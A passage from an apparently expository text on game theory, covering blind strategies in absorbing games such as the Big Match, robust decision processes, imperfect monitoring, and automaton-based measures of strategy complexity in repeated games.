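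If Player 2 always plays j, the game ends with probability about λA(j) at each stage. Discounting acts like a second way of ending the game, with probability λ at each stage. The odds that the game reaches an absorbing state before discounting stops it are therefore A(j) to 1. In the first case, the average permanent payoff is B(j)/A(j). In the second, Player 1 mostly receives g(j). For small λ, the discounted payoff is close to

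(g(j) + B(j)) / (1 + A(j)).

Player 1 chooses x and the αᵢ to maximize the lowest of these numbers over all columns. If the best x contains no risky actions, this maximum is v, or Player 1 can get arbitrarily close to v this way.

The automaton achieves the same payoffs without knowing λ. It has two memory states, Probe and Settle. In Probe it plays action i with probability αᵢ/ᾱ. In Settle it uses the lottery x, and it never leaves. It starts in Settle with probability 1/(1 + ᾱ) and otherwise in Probe. After each stage in Probe, it moves to Settle with the same probability.

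At the start and after each stage in Probe, there are three possibilities. The automaton settles with probability 1/(1 + ᾱ). It probes and ends the game with probability

ᾱ/(1 + ᾱ) × A(j)/ᾱ = A(j)/(1 + ᾱ).

Otherwise it probes without ending the game, and the same three possibilities arise again. The odds of ending the game before settling are therefore A(j) to 1, as in the discounted game, with the random move to Settle taking the place of discounting. The long-run payoff is also the same.

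If Player 2 mixes several columns, the payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from those columns, so it is at least the lowest of them. The automaton spends at most ᾱ stages in Probe on average, so these stages change the discounted payoff by at most λᾱ times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. This bound tends to 0 as λ tends to 0.

In the modified Big Match, ᾱ = 1, so the switching probability is 1/2, which gives the coin-until-Bottom automaton. If each Top ends the game with probability only 1/3, Player 1 needs three times as much probing, so ᾱ = 3 and the switching probability is 1/4. This automaton would play Top three times on average if the game never ended.

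If x contains a risky action, Player 1 needs only one memory state. In a product absorbing game, x can then end the game against every risky column, and no action can end it against the other columns. Player 1 can therefore play x at every stage, without the occasional actions, as in the variant of the Big Match with one fewer star.

Without the product structure, playing x might end the game against some columns but not others. This is not a problem in the discounted game, because the occasional actions are so rare that playing x nearly always ends the game first if it can. But the automaton starts by probing, so it might end the game badly against a column where x would have done well. In some absorbing games outside this class, no blind strategy is good enough.

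### What this changes for robust decision processes

Work on robust MDPs usually distinguishes stationary, Markovian and history-dependent policies. Grand-Clément notes that a history-dependent policy may require recording everything that has happened, which makes it hard to store and use. Randomised policies can also be hard to justify to practitioners, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

With (s,a)-rectangular sets, discounted problems have an optimal policy that is stationary and never randomises. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) traces this result to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Grand-Clément's lecture notes extend it to the long-run average when nature chooses from a finite set. If the uncertainty set is not rectangular at all, every optimal policy may have to randomise and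 use the history, and even computing the worst-case payoff of a given stationary policy is NP-hard.

*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) reports that, with s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy for the long-run average may not exist, and where one does exist, it may have to depend on the history. A strategy that depends on the history can still require very little memory. In the modified Big Match, for example, Markovian strategies fail, but Player 1 needs to remember only whether she has already played Bottom.

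The automaton is also easy to carry out because it needs no clock, no estimate of the discount rate and no information about the opponent's past actions. It tosses at most two coins on average and then always takes the same action, whereas the stationary policy for a known discount rate has to randomise at every stage while play is open. A designer who finds stationary policies inadequate could therefore try adding one bit of memory before adding a clock or a full history.

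That will not always be enough. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) summarises Grand-Clément and Vieille's work as showing that near-optimal policies may not be Markovian and that full history dependence is unavoidable in general. The same paper considers nature as a stationary opponent in problems without rectangular sets, and constructs an optimal policy that uses a sequence of statistical tests to learn from experience. This policy needs far more memory than the automaton, but it lets the decision maker benefit when the true odds are better than the worst case.

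The automaton's performance depends heavily on the assumption that nature never changes its choice. Like the single coin toss, the automaton receives 0 at every stage after the first if Player 2 plays Right once and then Left. A decision maker who expects the odds to change, even once, therefore cannot rely on it.

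## What does it cost to ignore the opponent's past actions?

The loss from blindness is the value of a game minus the best payoff that blind strategies can guarantee. In the Big Match with an unrestricted opponent, Player 1 loses 1/2, the whole value. In product absorbing games with a stationary opponent, the loss is zero, because Player 1 can come as close to the value as desired with an autonomous automaton, which is blind. Outside that class, blind strategies can fall short of the value even against a stationary opponent.

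### A column that ends the game

Grand-Clément and Vieille show this with another three-column version of the Big Match. This time Extra ends the game with a payoff of 1/2, whichever row Player 1 chooses.

| | Left | Right | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1* | 0* | 1/2* |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/2* |

The value is still 1/2. Player 2 can keep Player 1 from getting more than that by choosing Extra at the first stage. If Player 1 knows the discount rate λ, playing Top with probability λ/(1 + λ) at every stage gives 1/2 against Left and Right, as before, and Extra gives 1/2 anyway. In the long-run game, Blackwell and Ferguson's rule still comes as close to 1/2 as desired, because it never guarantees more than 1/2 and Extra gives exactly that. The game is not a product absorbing game, because Bottom can end it against Extra but not against Left or Right.

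Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that no blind strategy guarantees more than 1/3, and considering two stationary opponents is enough to see why. The game ends as soon as Player 1 plays Top, so all that matters about a blind strategy is when Player 1 would first play it. Let c be the probability that Player 1 would never play Top, however long the game continued.

Suppose the opponent always chooses Left. If Player 1 ever plays Top, the payoff is 1 at every stage from then on. If Player 1 never does, it is 0 at every stage. The long-run payoff is therefore 1 − c, where c is the probability that Player 1 never plays Top.

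The other opponent chooses Extra with a very small probability η and Right the rest of the time. There are three cases:

- Player 1 would never play Top. Extra eventually comes up and fixes the payoff at 1/2. This case has probability c.
- Player 1 plays Top before Extra comes up. Top meets Right, and Player 1 gets 0 from then on.
- Player 1 would play Top at some stage, but Extra comes up by then. The payoff is 1/2, but Player 2 can make this case as unlikely as desired. Player 2 knows the strategy, so can find a stage N after which a first Top is very unlikely, and then choose η much smaller than 1/N.

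Player 1 therefore gets at most slightly more than c/2 from the second opponent. The smaller of 1 − c and c/2 is at most 1/3, with equality only when c = 2/3. Neither opponent's lottery depends on λ, so the discounted payoffs approach these long-run payoffs as λ tends to 0.

We can check that a simple blind strategy reaches 1/3. Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/3 at stage 1, and Bottom for ever if the game is still open. Let Player 2 choose Left, Right and Extra with probabilities l, r and e. If e is 0, Player 1 expects l/3 + 2r/3, which is lowest against an opponent who always chooses Left, where it equals 1/3. If e is positive, Bottom for ever leads to a permanent 1/2, so the long-run payoff is

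(l + e/2)/3 + 2/3 × 1/2,

which is more than 1/3. A similar calculation shows that the strategy earns at least 1/3 at every discount rate, not only in the limit. The cost of blindness against stationary opponents is therefore exactly 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

Tossing a coin once to choose between Top and Bottom guarantees Player 1 a payoff of 1/2 against every stationary opponent in the ordinary Big Match, but only 1/4 in this game. If the opponent always plays Right in the Big Match, Player 1 gets 1 per stage forever by settling on Bottom. In this game, the opponent can halve that payoff by playing Extra on rare occasions, while leaving Top almost as bad for Player 1 as before.

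Player 1 could deal with the rare Extra if they knew λ. The discounted strategy spreads its one Top over about 1/λ stages. If Extra is common on that timescale, it usually ends the game at 1/2 before Player 1 risks playing Top. If Extra is rarer, discounting makes it almost irrelevant. A blind strategy that has to work for every small λ cannot wait long enough, because Player 2 can always make Extra even rarer.

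Against an unrestricted opponent, Player 1 again loses the whole 1/2 by playing a blind strategy. Player 2 can reply as in the Big Match, by playing Right for a long time and then Left, without ever using Extra.

### What looking buys

Player 1 can recover the missing 1/6 by observing Player 2's actions before deciding whether to play Top. Player 1 first plays Bottom for n stages. If the game has not ended by then, Player 1 plays Top if Player 2 has played Left at least as often as Right, and otherwise plays Bottom forever.

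We can work out how much this strategy can lose against a stationary opponent. Consider first an opponent who favours Right, and let d be the amount by which Left's share of the Lefts and Rights falls short of 1/2. If Left makes up 45% of them, for example, d is 0.05. Bottom for ever earns at least 1/2 against this opponent, and Top earns at least 1/2 − d. Player 1 loses only if Left happens to come up at least as often as Right during the watch. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how often a random sample misleads, the probability of this is at most exp(−2nd²). The expected loss is then at most

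d × exp(−2nd²),

which is largest when d = 1/(2√n), where it is about 0.30/√n. With n = 920, the loss is at most 0.01.

If the opponent favours Left, Top earns at least 1/2. Player 1 may choose Bottom by mistake, but the sample is right at least as often as it is wrong, and the gains from correct choices at least offset the losses from wrong ones. In the discounted game, the stages spent watching can lower Player 1's payoff by at most a further nλ/2.

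Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound. Under a normal approximation to the count, the largest loss is about 0.085/√n, so about 75 stages are enough to reduce it to 0.01.

A finite automaton can carry out this strategy because n is fixed. It has to keep track of how many stages it has observed, which column is ahead, and by how much. A direct implementation needs n(n + 1)/2 memory states for observing and two for the final choice, or 2,852 in all when n is 75.

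Player 1 needs far fewer memory states if the observation period has no fixed length. The automaton remembers only how far Left or Right is ahead, and plays Bottom until one of them leads by seven. It then plays Top if Left leads, or Bottom forever if Right leads. The lead can take 13 values during the observation period, from six for Right to six for Left, so 15 memory states are enough, including one for each final decision.

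If Right is k times as likely as Left, the probability that Left gets seven ahead first is 1/(1 + k⁷), by the formula for the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one runs out of money. The expected loss is therefore at most d/(1 + k⁷). This bound is greatest, at just under 0.01, when k is about 1.2. Watching takes at most 49 stages on average. The automaton does not randomise, because Player 2's lottery provides the random sample.

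The table compares long-run payoffs. In the last two columns, Player 2 chooses Extra once in a thousand stages on average.

| Strategy | Always Left | Always Right | Left, rarely Extra | Right, rarely Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at stage 1, then Bottom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Top with probability 1/3 at stage 1, then Bottom | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Watch for 920 stages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
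| Watch until one column is seven ahead | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The long watch does worse than the short one in the third column because Extra often ends the game at 1/2 before Player 1 can take advantage of all the Lefts. Both watching strategies fail against an opponent who can change columns, because Player 2 can choose Left until Player 1 is about to play Top, then switch to Right and hold Player 1 to 0.

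### When Player 1 cannot look

In some games with imperfect monitoring, Player 1 has no choice about being blind. *On the MaxMin Value of Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2001) uses a model in which each player learns the new state after every stage and receives a private signal, whose probabilities depend on the state and both actions. Players remember their own actions and signals, but they do not learn the opponent's action or the stage payoff. The payoff has to stay hidden because it can reveal the opponent's action. In the Big Match, for example, Player 1 could infer from a payoff of 0 after Bottom that Player 2 chose Left.

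If Player 1's signals contain only the state and Player 1's own action, the strategies available to Player 1 are exactly the blind ones. Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Uniform value and decidability in ergodic blind stochastic games*, use the phrase "blind stochastic games" differently, for games in which the players never learn the state.

With imperfect monitoring, the max-min and the min-max can differ. The max-min is the most that Player 1 can guarantee, up to an arbitrarily small error, in all sufficiently long games. Against any strategy of Player 1, Player 2 has a reply that holds the payoff to about this level. The min-max is the lowest payoff to which Player 2 can hold Player 1 when Player 2 chooses a strategy first and Player 1 replies to it. If the two are equal, the game has a value. Mertens and Neyman proved that they are always equal when both players observe everything.

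The Big Match without signals has no value, because its max-min is 0 and its min-max is 1/2 (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2002, *Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring*). Player 1 cannot guarantee a positive amount, because Player 2 can reply to any blind strategy by playing Right and then Left. Player 2 cannot guarantee less than 1/2, because Player 1 can wait for the first stage at which Left is more likely than Right, as in Neyman's short proof.

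Neither reply requires the player to see anything, because the replying player knows the other's strategy and can calculate the other's likely actions at each stage. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Jean-Michel Coulomb with discovering that the max-min of an absorbing game does not depend on what Player 2 observes, and that the min-max does not depend on what Player 1 observes. Taking away Player 1's observations therefore does not change the min-max. If Player 2 still observes everything, the min-max is the value of the original game, and the gap between the max-min and the min-max is what Player 1 loses by being blind.

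The gap disappears if the players know the length of the game or the discount rate, because their optimal Markovian strategies never use the hidden actions.

### What a blind player can still guarantee

Coulomb (1992, *Repeated games with absorbing states and no signals*) proved that the max-min and the min-max exist in every absorbing game whose players recall only their own moves. In these games, Player 1 can guarantee the max-min, up to a small error, with stationary strategies. A blind player in an absorbing game therefore cannot guarantee more against an unrestricted opponent by keeping track of the stage number or remembering their own past actions.

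This makes the blind guarantee easy to calculate. For a given lottery over Player 1's actions, each column has a value. If the lottery can end the game against that column, the value is the average permanent payoff when the game ends. Otherwise it is the average stage payoff. The lottery guarantees the lowest of these values, and Player 1 looks for the lottery that maximizes this guarantee.

In the Big Match, a blind player can guarantee only 0, the lowest payoff, because any lottery that includes Top can end the game at 0 against Right, and a lottery without Top earns 0 against Left. A blind player can guarantee more than the lowest payoff in some games. If we change the payoff for Bottom against Left from 0 to 1/2, always choosing Bottom guarantees 1/2. This is the best a blind player can do, since including Top still brings the guarantee down to 0. The value of this game is 2/3, which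 Player 2 can enforce by choosing Left with probability 2/3 at every stage, so a blind player guarantees 1/6 less than the value.

The second column of figures below shows the results of the same calculation for the other versions of the Big Match. The last column shows the best blind guarantee when Player 2 has to be stationary.

| Game | Value | Blind guarantee, any opponent | Blind guarantee, stationary opponent |
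|---|---|---|---|
| Big Match | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| With Extra, which pays 1/2 and lets play go on | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| With Extra, which ends the game at 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Bottom pays 1/2 against Left | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Top against Right pays 0 without ending the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Blindness costs nothing in the last game even when the opponent is unrestricted, because Player 1 has ε-optimal stationary strategies there.

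### Partial and late information

Player 1 may also receive only partial information about Player 2's actions. Coulomb (1999) proved in *Generalized "Big-Match"* that the max-min exists in a class of games with signals that generalises the Big Match. Coulomb (2001) extended this to all absorbing games in which each player gets a random signal that depends on both actions. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille then proved that the max-min exists in all finite stochastic games with such signals.

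Their method depends on which lotteries of Player 2 look the same to Player 1. Suppose Player 1 uses a lottery x in a game with discount rate λ. Two lotteries of Player 2 are indistinguishable if they give the same probabilities of signals and new states after every action that x plays with probability at least λ/ε. The comparison leaves out other actions because x plays them too rarely. For each lottery y of Player 2, let r̃(x, y) be the lowest average stage payoff that any lottery indistinguishable from y gives Player 1.

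Rosenberg and colleagues put this pessimistic payoff into Shapley's equation in place of the real one:

w(z) = the highest over x of the lowest over y of [λ r̃(x, y) + (1 − λ) × (expected w at the next state)].

The solution w depends on λ and ε. Its limit, as first λ and then ε tends to 0, is the max-min.

We can see how this works in the Big Match without signals. Let p be the probability of Top in Player 1's lottery:

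- If p is at least λ/ε, Top is frequent enough to count as a test. Player 2 chooses Right, and the game ends at 0 so early that w is less than ε.
- If p is below λ/ε, only Bottom counts, and Player 1 learns nothing from playing it. Left and Right are therefore indistinguishable. The equation lets Player 2 combine the transitions of Right with the stage payoffs of Left, so Top leads to a permanent 0 and Bottom also pays 0. This makes w at most λ.

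Both bounds tend to 0. Player 2 cannot play Right and Left at the same stage, but can play them one after the other. In the general proof, Player 2 first plays for favourable transitions and later switches to the indistinguishable lottery with the lowest payoffs. By then, Player 1 is so unlikely to make another informative test that they will probably not notice the change.

To guarantee the max-min when there are signals, Player 1 can adapt Mertens and Neyman's strategy. That strategy keeps a counter of stage payoffs, which Player 1 no longer sees. Player 1 therefore divides the game into blocks and uses a fixed lottery throughout each one. At the end of a block, Player 1 finds the lottery of Player 2 that best fits the signals and records in the counter the lowest payoff consistent with that lottery. This is enough for absorbing games. With several states, Player 2 can also follow cycles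 that a separate estimate for each state would miss, and Rosenberg and colleagues need a much longer proof to deal with them.

An unreliable signal can be as good as full observation in the long run. Suppose that, after each Bottom in the Big Match, Player 1 receives a signal that identifies Player 2's column correctly 51% of the time. Different lotteries of Player 2 now produce different frequencies of signals, so Player 1 can eventually distinguish any two of them. The pessimistic payoff equals the real one, and the max-min is 1/2 again. Player 1 needs more time, because constant Left produces the signal "Left" at 51% of stages and constant Right at 49%, and this difference takes about 10,000 stages to reach four times the standard error.

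Players can also receive information late without any loss, if the delay grows slowly enough. *Stochastic Games with Information Lag* (Levy, 2009) proves this for finite stochastic games and for absorbing games with compact action sets.

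## How is a strategy's complexity measured, and must a best reply be more complex?

Automata of different sizes can play the same strategy. Tit-for-tat needs two memory states, one for each action, but an automaton with twenty states can also play it while keeping an unnecessary count of the stages from one to ten. To compare strategies, we need a measure that depends only on the strategy. Economists developed such measures for repeated games, in which the players face the same table of payoffs, the stage game, at every stage. The players' interests need not be opposed here, so each player has a separate payoff.

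The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, use these payoffs, with Player 1's listed first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player always gains 1 at the current stage by defecting instead of cooperating, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

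### Counting continuations

After any history, a deterministic strategy still specifies what to do however the game goes on. These remaining instructions are themselves a strategy for the repeated game, called the continuation after that history. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define a strategy's complexity as the number of different continuations it has across all possible histories.

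Tit-for-tat has only two continuations. If the opponent has just cooperated, the player continues with tit-for-tat itself, and if the opponent has just defected, with a version that defects first and then copies the opponent. Grim trigger, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever, also has two.

| Strategy | Continuations | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Itself | 1 |
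| Tit-for-tat | Itself; the version that starts with Defect | 2 |
| Grim trigger | Itself; always defect | 2 |
| Defect only after the opponent's last two actions were Defect | One each for no recent defection, one, and two in a row | 3 |
| Cooperate only at square-numbered stages | A different one after every stage | Infinite |

Kalai and Stanford observe that this number equals the size of the smallest automaton that can play the strategy. An automaton's future behaviour depends only on its current memory state, so it needs at least one memory state for each continuation. One for each is also enough, because we can build an automaton whose memory states are the continuations themselves. In each state, it plays the continuation's first action, observes both players' actions, and moves to the state for what remains of the continuation.

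Kalai and Stanford's count includes histories that the strategy would never produce. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* leaves these out and uses automata that observe only the opponent's actions. Suppose a player always cooperates, but would defect forever after defecting once by mistake. This strategy has complexity 2 by Kalai and Stanford's count and 1 by Neyman's, because the mistake never happens if the player follows the strategy. The larger count is the relevant one for studying how players would behave after a mistake.

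Neyman extends the count to strategies that randomise their actions. By this count, Blackwell and Ferguson's rule for the Big Match has infinite complexity, because after each history Player 1 continues with the same rule for a different M. The number of continuations still equals the number of memory states only if the initial state is fixed and updating is deterministic. The Never and Eventually automaton has two memory states but a random initial state. Its chance of playing Top keeps falling during a run of Bottoms, so as a behaviour strategy it has infinitely many continuations.

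### Approximating an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this also holds in the play that follows every history, including histories that arise only when someone deviates from their strategy. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε in this way.

Some equilibrium strategies are infinitely complex, but Kalai and Stanford proved that finite automata can come close to the same payoffs. For any discount rate λ, any error ε > 0 and any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the discounted game, there are finite automata that form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium and give each player a payoff within ε of their original payoff.

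Burkov and Chaib-draa sketch the proof. With two players, we can plot each pair of payoffs as a point in the plane and divide the plane into small squares. For each square that contains an equilibrium payoff, we choose one equilibrium whose payoffs lie there. These squares are the memory states. In each state, the players take the chosen equilibrium's first actions. They then move to the square that contains the payoffs of its continuation, and follow the equilibrium chosen for that square instead of the original continuation.

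Each substitution changes the promised payoffs by at most the side of a square, and discounting keeps the sum of these errors finite. Squares with side λ²ε/2 are small enough. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the side is 0.0005, and the square of payoffs between −1 and 3 divides into 64 million smaller squares. This is an upper limit, and many equilibria need far less. For example, two players who use grim trigger are in an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium if λ is at most 2/3.

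The theorem is about payoffs, so the automata may eventually play quite differently from the strategies they replace. It also relies on discounting. As λ tends to 0, the size of the squares also tends to 0, so the proof gives no finite automaton for the long-run average.

### Bounded recall and entropy

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation*, describe finite automata and bounded recall as the two most common models of bounded complexity in repeated games. A strategy has k-recall if each action depends only on what happened in the last k stages. During the first k stages, an invented history supplies the missing stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, k stages have 4ᵏ possible histories, so an automaton with 4ᵏ memory states can play any k-recall strategy. For k = 10, that is about a million states.

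Tit-for-tat has 1-recall. Whether grim trigger has finite recall depends on what the player recalls, and Neyman notes that authors differ on this. If players recall only the opponent's last k actions, they cannot distinguish an old defection followed by k cooperations from a clean record, so no finite k is enough. If they also recall their own actions, one stage is enough to play as grim trigger would, because a player who defected at the last stage must already have been triggered. The same is true of the earlier strategy of playing Bottom until the first Left and Top afterwards.

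Other automata have no finite recall even when players recall their own actions. Suppose a player cooperates until the opponent has defected twice in total, and then defects for ever. Three memory states are enough to record whether the opponent has defected never, once, or at least twice. For any k, suppose one opponent defects at stage 1, cooperates for the next k stages and then defects again, while a second opponent does the same except that it cooperates at stage 1. The player has cooperated throughout in both cases and the last k stages are identical, but it must now defect against the first opponent and cooperate with the second. This strategy is an example of the trigger strategies in *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (Neyman and Okada, 2009).

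Neyman and Okada also let recall grow during the game. In their model, a player draws a deterministic plan by lottery before play, and every plan in the lottery must respect the recall limit. The opponent has unlimited memory, and the payoff is the long-run average. A player who could toss a fresh coin at each stage of Odd and Even would need no memory, but here the unpredictable actions must come from a fixed plan. If recall at stage t is below K₀ log t, for a certain constant K₀, the player can guarantee only the payoff that a single predictable action guarantees, which is 0 in Odd and Even. If recall is at least K₁ log t, for some larger constant K₁, the player can guarantee the full value of 1/2, even though the recalled stages are a vanishing share of the past.

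This result relies on a different measure of a strategy, its unpredictability. The strategic entropy of a mixed strategy is the maximum entropy, in bits, of the resulting play over all deterministic plans of the opponent. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If each player has two actions, there are about 10²³ deterministic automata with ten memory states and a given initial state. A random choice among them therefore has at most 77 bits of entropy, an average of less than 0.08 bits per stage over 1,000 stages.

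Neyman and Okada use such counts to bound what a player can guarantee. Suppose the number of the player's plans that an opponent could tell apart within t stages grows no faster than 2^(γt), so that the player has at most about γ bits per stage. In Odd and Even, their bound is then γ/2 for γ up to 1. With half a bit per stage, for example, the player can guarantee at most 1/4 in the long run, by being unpredictable at half of the stages and predictable at the others.

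### When players care about complexity

Limits on memory can make cooperation possible where full rationality rules it out. If two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma T times, both defect at the last stage, so neither has a reason to cooperate at the stage before, and so on back to the start. Neyman showed in 1985 that players can come close to constant cooperation if they have to use finite automata with a limited number of states. For any k, if T is large enough and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in mixed strategies with payoffs within 1/k of those from constant cooperation. Burkov and Chaib-draa explain that one player follows a complicated sequence of actions that the other has to keep track of, and that a profitable deviation would take more memory states than the other player has.

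In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein let the players of an infinitely repeated game choose how complex to be. Rubinstein and Abreu analyse the resulting "machine game" in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1988). Each player chooses an automaton, preferring a higher payoff and, among automata with equal payoffs, the one with fewer memory states. Two players using tit-for-tat are not in equilibrium in this game. Against tit-for-tat, a player can save a memory state by always cooperating, without lowering their payoff. The other player can then do better by always defecting, and both end up defecting.

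Cooperation can survive if the players need all their memory states. Suppose an automaton starts in a state called Test, where it defects. It moves to Trust if the opponent also defects and otherwise stays in Test. In Trust it cooperates, and it returns to Test if the opponent defects. Two such automata defect once and then cooperate forever, for a long-run average of 2. Both one-state automata earn less against this opponent. Always cooperating earns −1, because the opponent never leaves Test, and always defecting earns 1.5. A player therefore cannot drop a state without losing payoff. Rubinstein's original solution was stricter and required the choice of automaton to remain optimal at every later stage. Under that requirement, each player would discard Test once cooperation had begun, and cooperation would break down as it does with tit-for-tat.

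Rubinstein and Abreu show that, with discounting, the two automata in an equilibrium of the machine game must have the same number of memory states, and whenever one of them plays the same action at two stages, the other must also repeat its own action at those stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players must therefore either match each other's actions at every stage or take opposite actions at every stage. Kalai and Stanford show, without assuming that players prefer simpler strategies, that for almost all two-player stage games, if a subgame-perfect equilibrium is robust to changes in the discount rate, its two strategies are equally complex.

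### Replying to a known automaton

These results suggest that a player gains nothing by being more complex than the opponent. We can see why by supposing Player 2 knows Player 1's automaton and only has to find the best reply.

If Player 1 uses tit-for-tat, Player 2 faces a decision problem with two states, one where Player 1 is about to cooperate and one where Player 1 is about to defect. Player 2's own action determines the next state. By always cooperating, Player 2 earns 2 per stage. By always defecting, Player 2 earns 3 once and 0 afterwards, which is worth 3λ. Alternating between Defect and Cooperate gives 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, which is worth (2 + λ)/(2 − λ). Always cooperating is best if λ is at most 2/3, and always defecting is best otherwise. In both cases, Player 2 has a best reply that uses one memory state, although tit-for-tat uses two.

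Suppose Player 1's automaton has k memory states and deterministic updating. Player 2 knows the initial state and the update rule and observes the actions, so Player 2 can always work out the current memory state. Player 1's future play depends on the past only through that state. Player 2 therefore faces a Markov decision process with k states, which has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state. Player 2 can carry out this policy with a copy of Player 1's memory and a different action rule. Player 2 therefore has a best reply that uses at most k memory states and doesn't randomise, even if Player 1 does.

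The argument also works in stochastic games, and in the Big Match it gives Player 2 a better reply than the earlier one. The Calm and Alarmed automaton, which plays Top with probability 1/10 after a Left and never after a Right, still earned 0.01 against occasional random Lefts. If Player 2 instead alternates between Left and Right, Player 1 always plays Bottom against Left, and the payoff in those rounds is 0. Against each Right, Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/10, and Top fixes the payoff at 0 from then on. Player 1's long-run payoff is therefore exactly 0, and Player 2 uses two memory states and no randomness.

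A best reply may need more memory than the strategy it answers if Player 2 cannot follow Player 1's memory. If the hider in Odd and Even tosses a coin once before play and then makes the same choice at every stage, each of the two possible plans needs only one memory state. The guesser needs two, to remember after stage 1 which plan the hider is using.

### Replying to a summary of the past

An automaton's memory state summarizes the history. More generally, a summary is any function φ that assigns to each history an element of some set X, which may be infinite. A strategy is φ-based if its actions depend on the history only through φ (and, in a stochastic game, on the current state). In *Should I Remember More Than You?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený generalize the question about automata by asking whether Player 2 has a φ-based best reply when Player 1's strategy is φ-based.

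Levínský and colleagues show that the answer can be no. In their example, Player 2's payoff depends only on whether Player 1 gives Player 2 a point. If we call Player 2's actions Left and Right, the summary is "give" in two cases:

- one stage has passed, and Player 2 chose Left at it;
- three stages have passed, and Player 2 chose Right at the third.

The summary is "keep" after all other histories, and Player 1 does what the summary indicates. Player 2 can therefore earn two points by choosing Left at stage 1 and Right at stage 3. But the summary is "keep" before both of these stages, so a φ-based reply must choose Left with the same probability x at both. It then earns x + (1 − x) = 1 point on average, before discounting. Here Player 2 gains from remembering more than Player 1 does.

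The trouble is that nobody could maintain this summary from the summary alone. If it is "keep" and Player 2 chooses Right, the next summary is "keep" at stage 1 but "give" at stage 3. Levínský and colleagues call a summary recursive if its next value depends only on its present value and the latest actions:

φ(a₁, …, aₜ) = g(φ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), aₜ),

where aₜ stands for both players' actions at stage t and g is a fixed function. If φ is recursive, every φ-based strategy has a deterministic φ-based best reply in the discounted game. The proof is the one for automata, with the values of φ as the states of Player 2's decision problem. In the example, adding the stage number to the summary makes it recursive, and Player 2 can then earn both points with it.

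The memory state of an automaton with deterministic updating is recursive. So are the last k stages, since Player 2 can drop the oldest stage and add the newest. Recall that varies over time is recursive only if it grows by at most one stage at a time. A player who recalls one stage now and three at the next stage would have to recover a stage already forgotten. The stage number is recursive too, so in a discounted game every Markovian strategy has a deterministic Markovian best reply. Player 2's switch from Right to Left in the long-run Big Match is also deterministic and Markovian.

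If the summary has finitely many values and the game has finitely many states and actions, a single φ-based reply is optimal for every small enough discount rate and for the long-run average. This can fail when the players have infinitely many actions. Suppose each chooses a number from 0 to 1, Player 2 receives the sum, and Player 1 chooses 1 if Player 2's last number was below 1 and 0 otherwise. Player 2 wants to choose a number as close to 1 as possible without reaching it, so there is no best reply of any complexity.

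### How hard is the reply to find?

A small best reply may still take a long time to compute. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988), *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) and *On players with a bounded number of states* (Papadimitriou, 1992) study this computation under different assumptions. In the table, "easy" means that some algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the length of the input, and "hard" means that no such algorithm exists, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

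| Source | Input | Limit | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilboa | The stage game and one automaton for each opponent | Number of players fixed | Easy |
| Gilboa | The same | None | Hard |
| Ben-Porath | A two-player stage game and a lottery over the opponent's automata | Number of automata in the lottery fixed | Easy |
| Ben-Porath | The same | None | Hard |
| Papadimitriou | The opponent's automaton in the prisoner's dilemma | Reply may have at least as many memory states as the opponent | Easy |
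| Papadimitriou | The same | Reply may have to be smaller than the opponent's automaton | Hard |

With one opponent, the decision problem has as many states as the opponent's automaton, and standard methods solve it quickly. With several opponents, the player has to keep track of every combination of their memory states. Ten opponents with ten memory states each have 10¹⁰ combinations, although their automata have only 100 memory states in total. The same happens with one opponent if the player does not know which of ten automata the opponent has drawn. Ben-Porath found that checking whether a given automaton is a best reply is also hard. If the number of automata the opponent may draw from is fixed, finding a best reply and checking one both become easy, even when the player is also uncertain about the stage game.

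Burkov and Chaib-draa report Papadimitriou's result that finding a best reply is harder when the player's memory is limited. A player with enough memory can solve the decision problem and copy the opponent's memory. A player with less has to decide which of the opponent's memory states to treat alike, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. Against the automaton with states Test and Trust, a player with one memory state has only two deterministic strategies, and always defecting is the better one. With m memory states and two actions for each player, there are 2ᵐ × m²ᵐ automata to consider.

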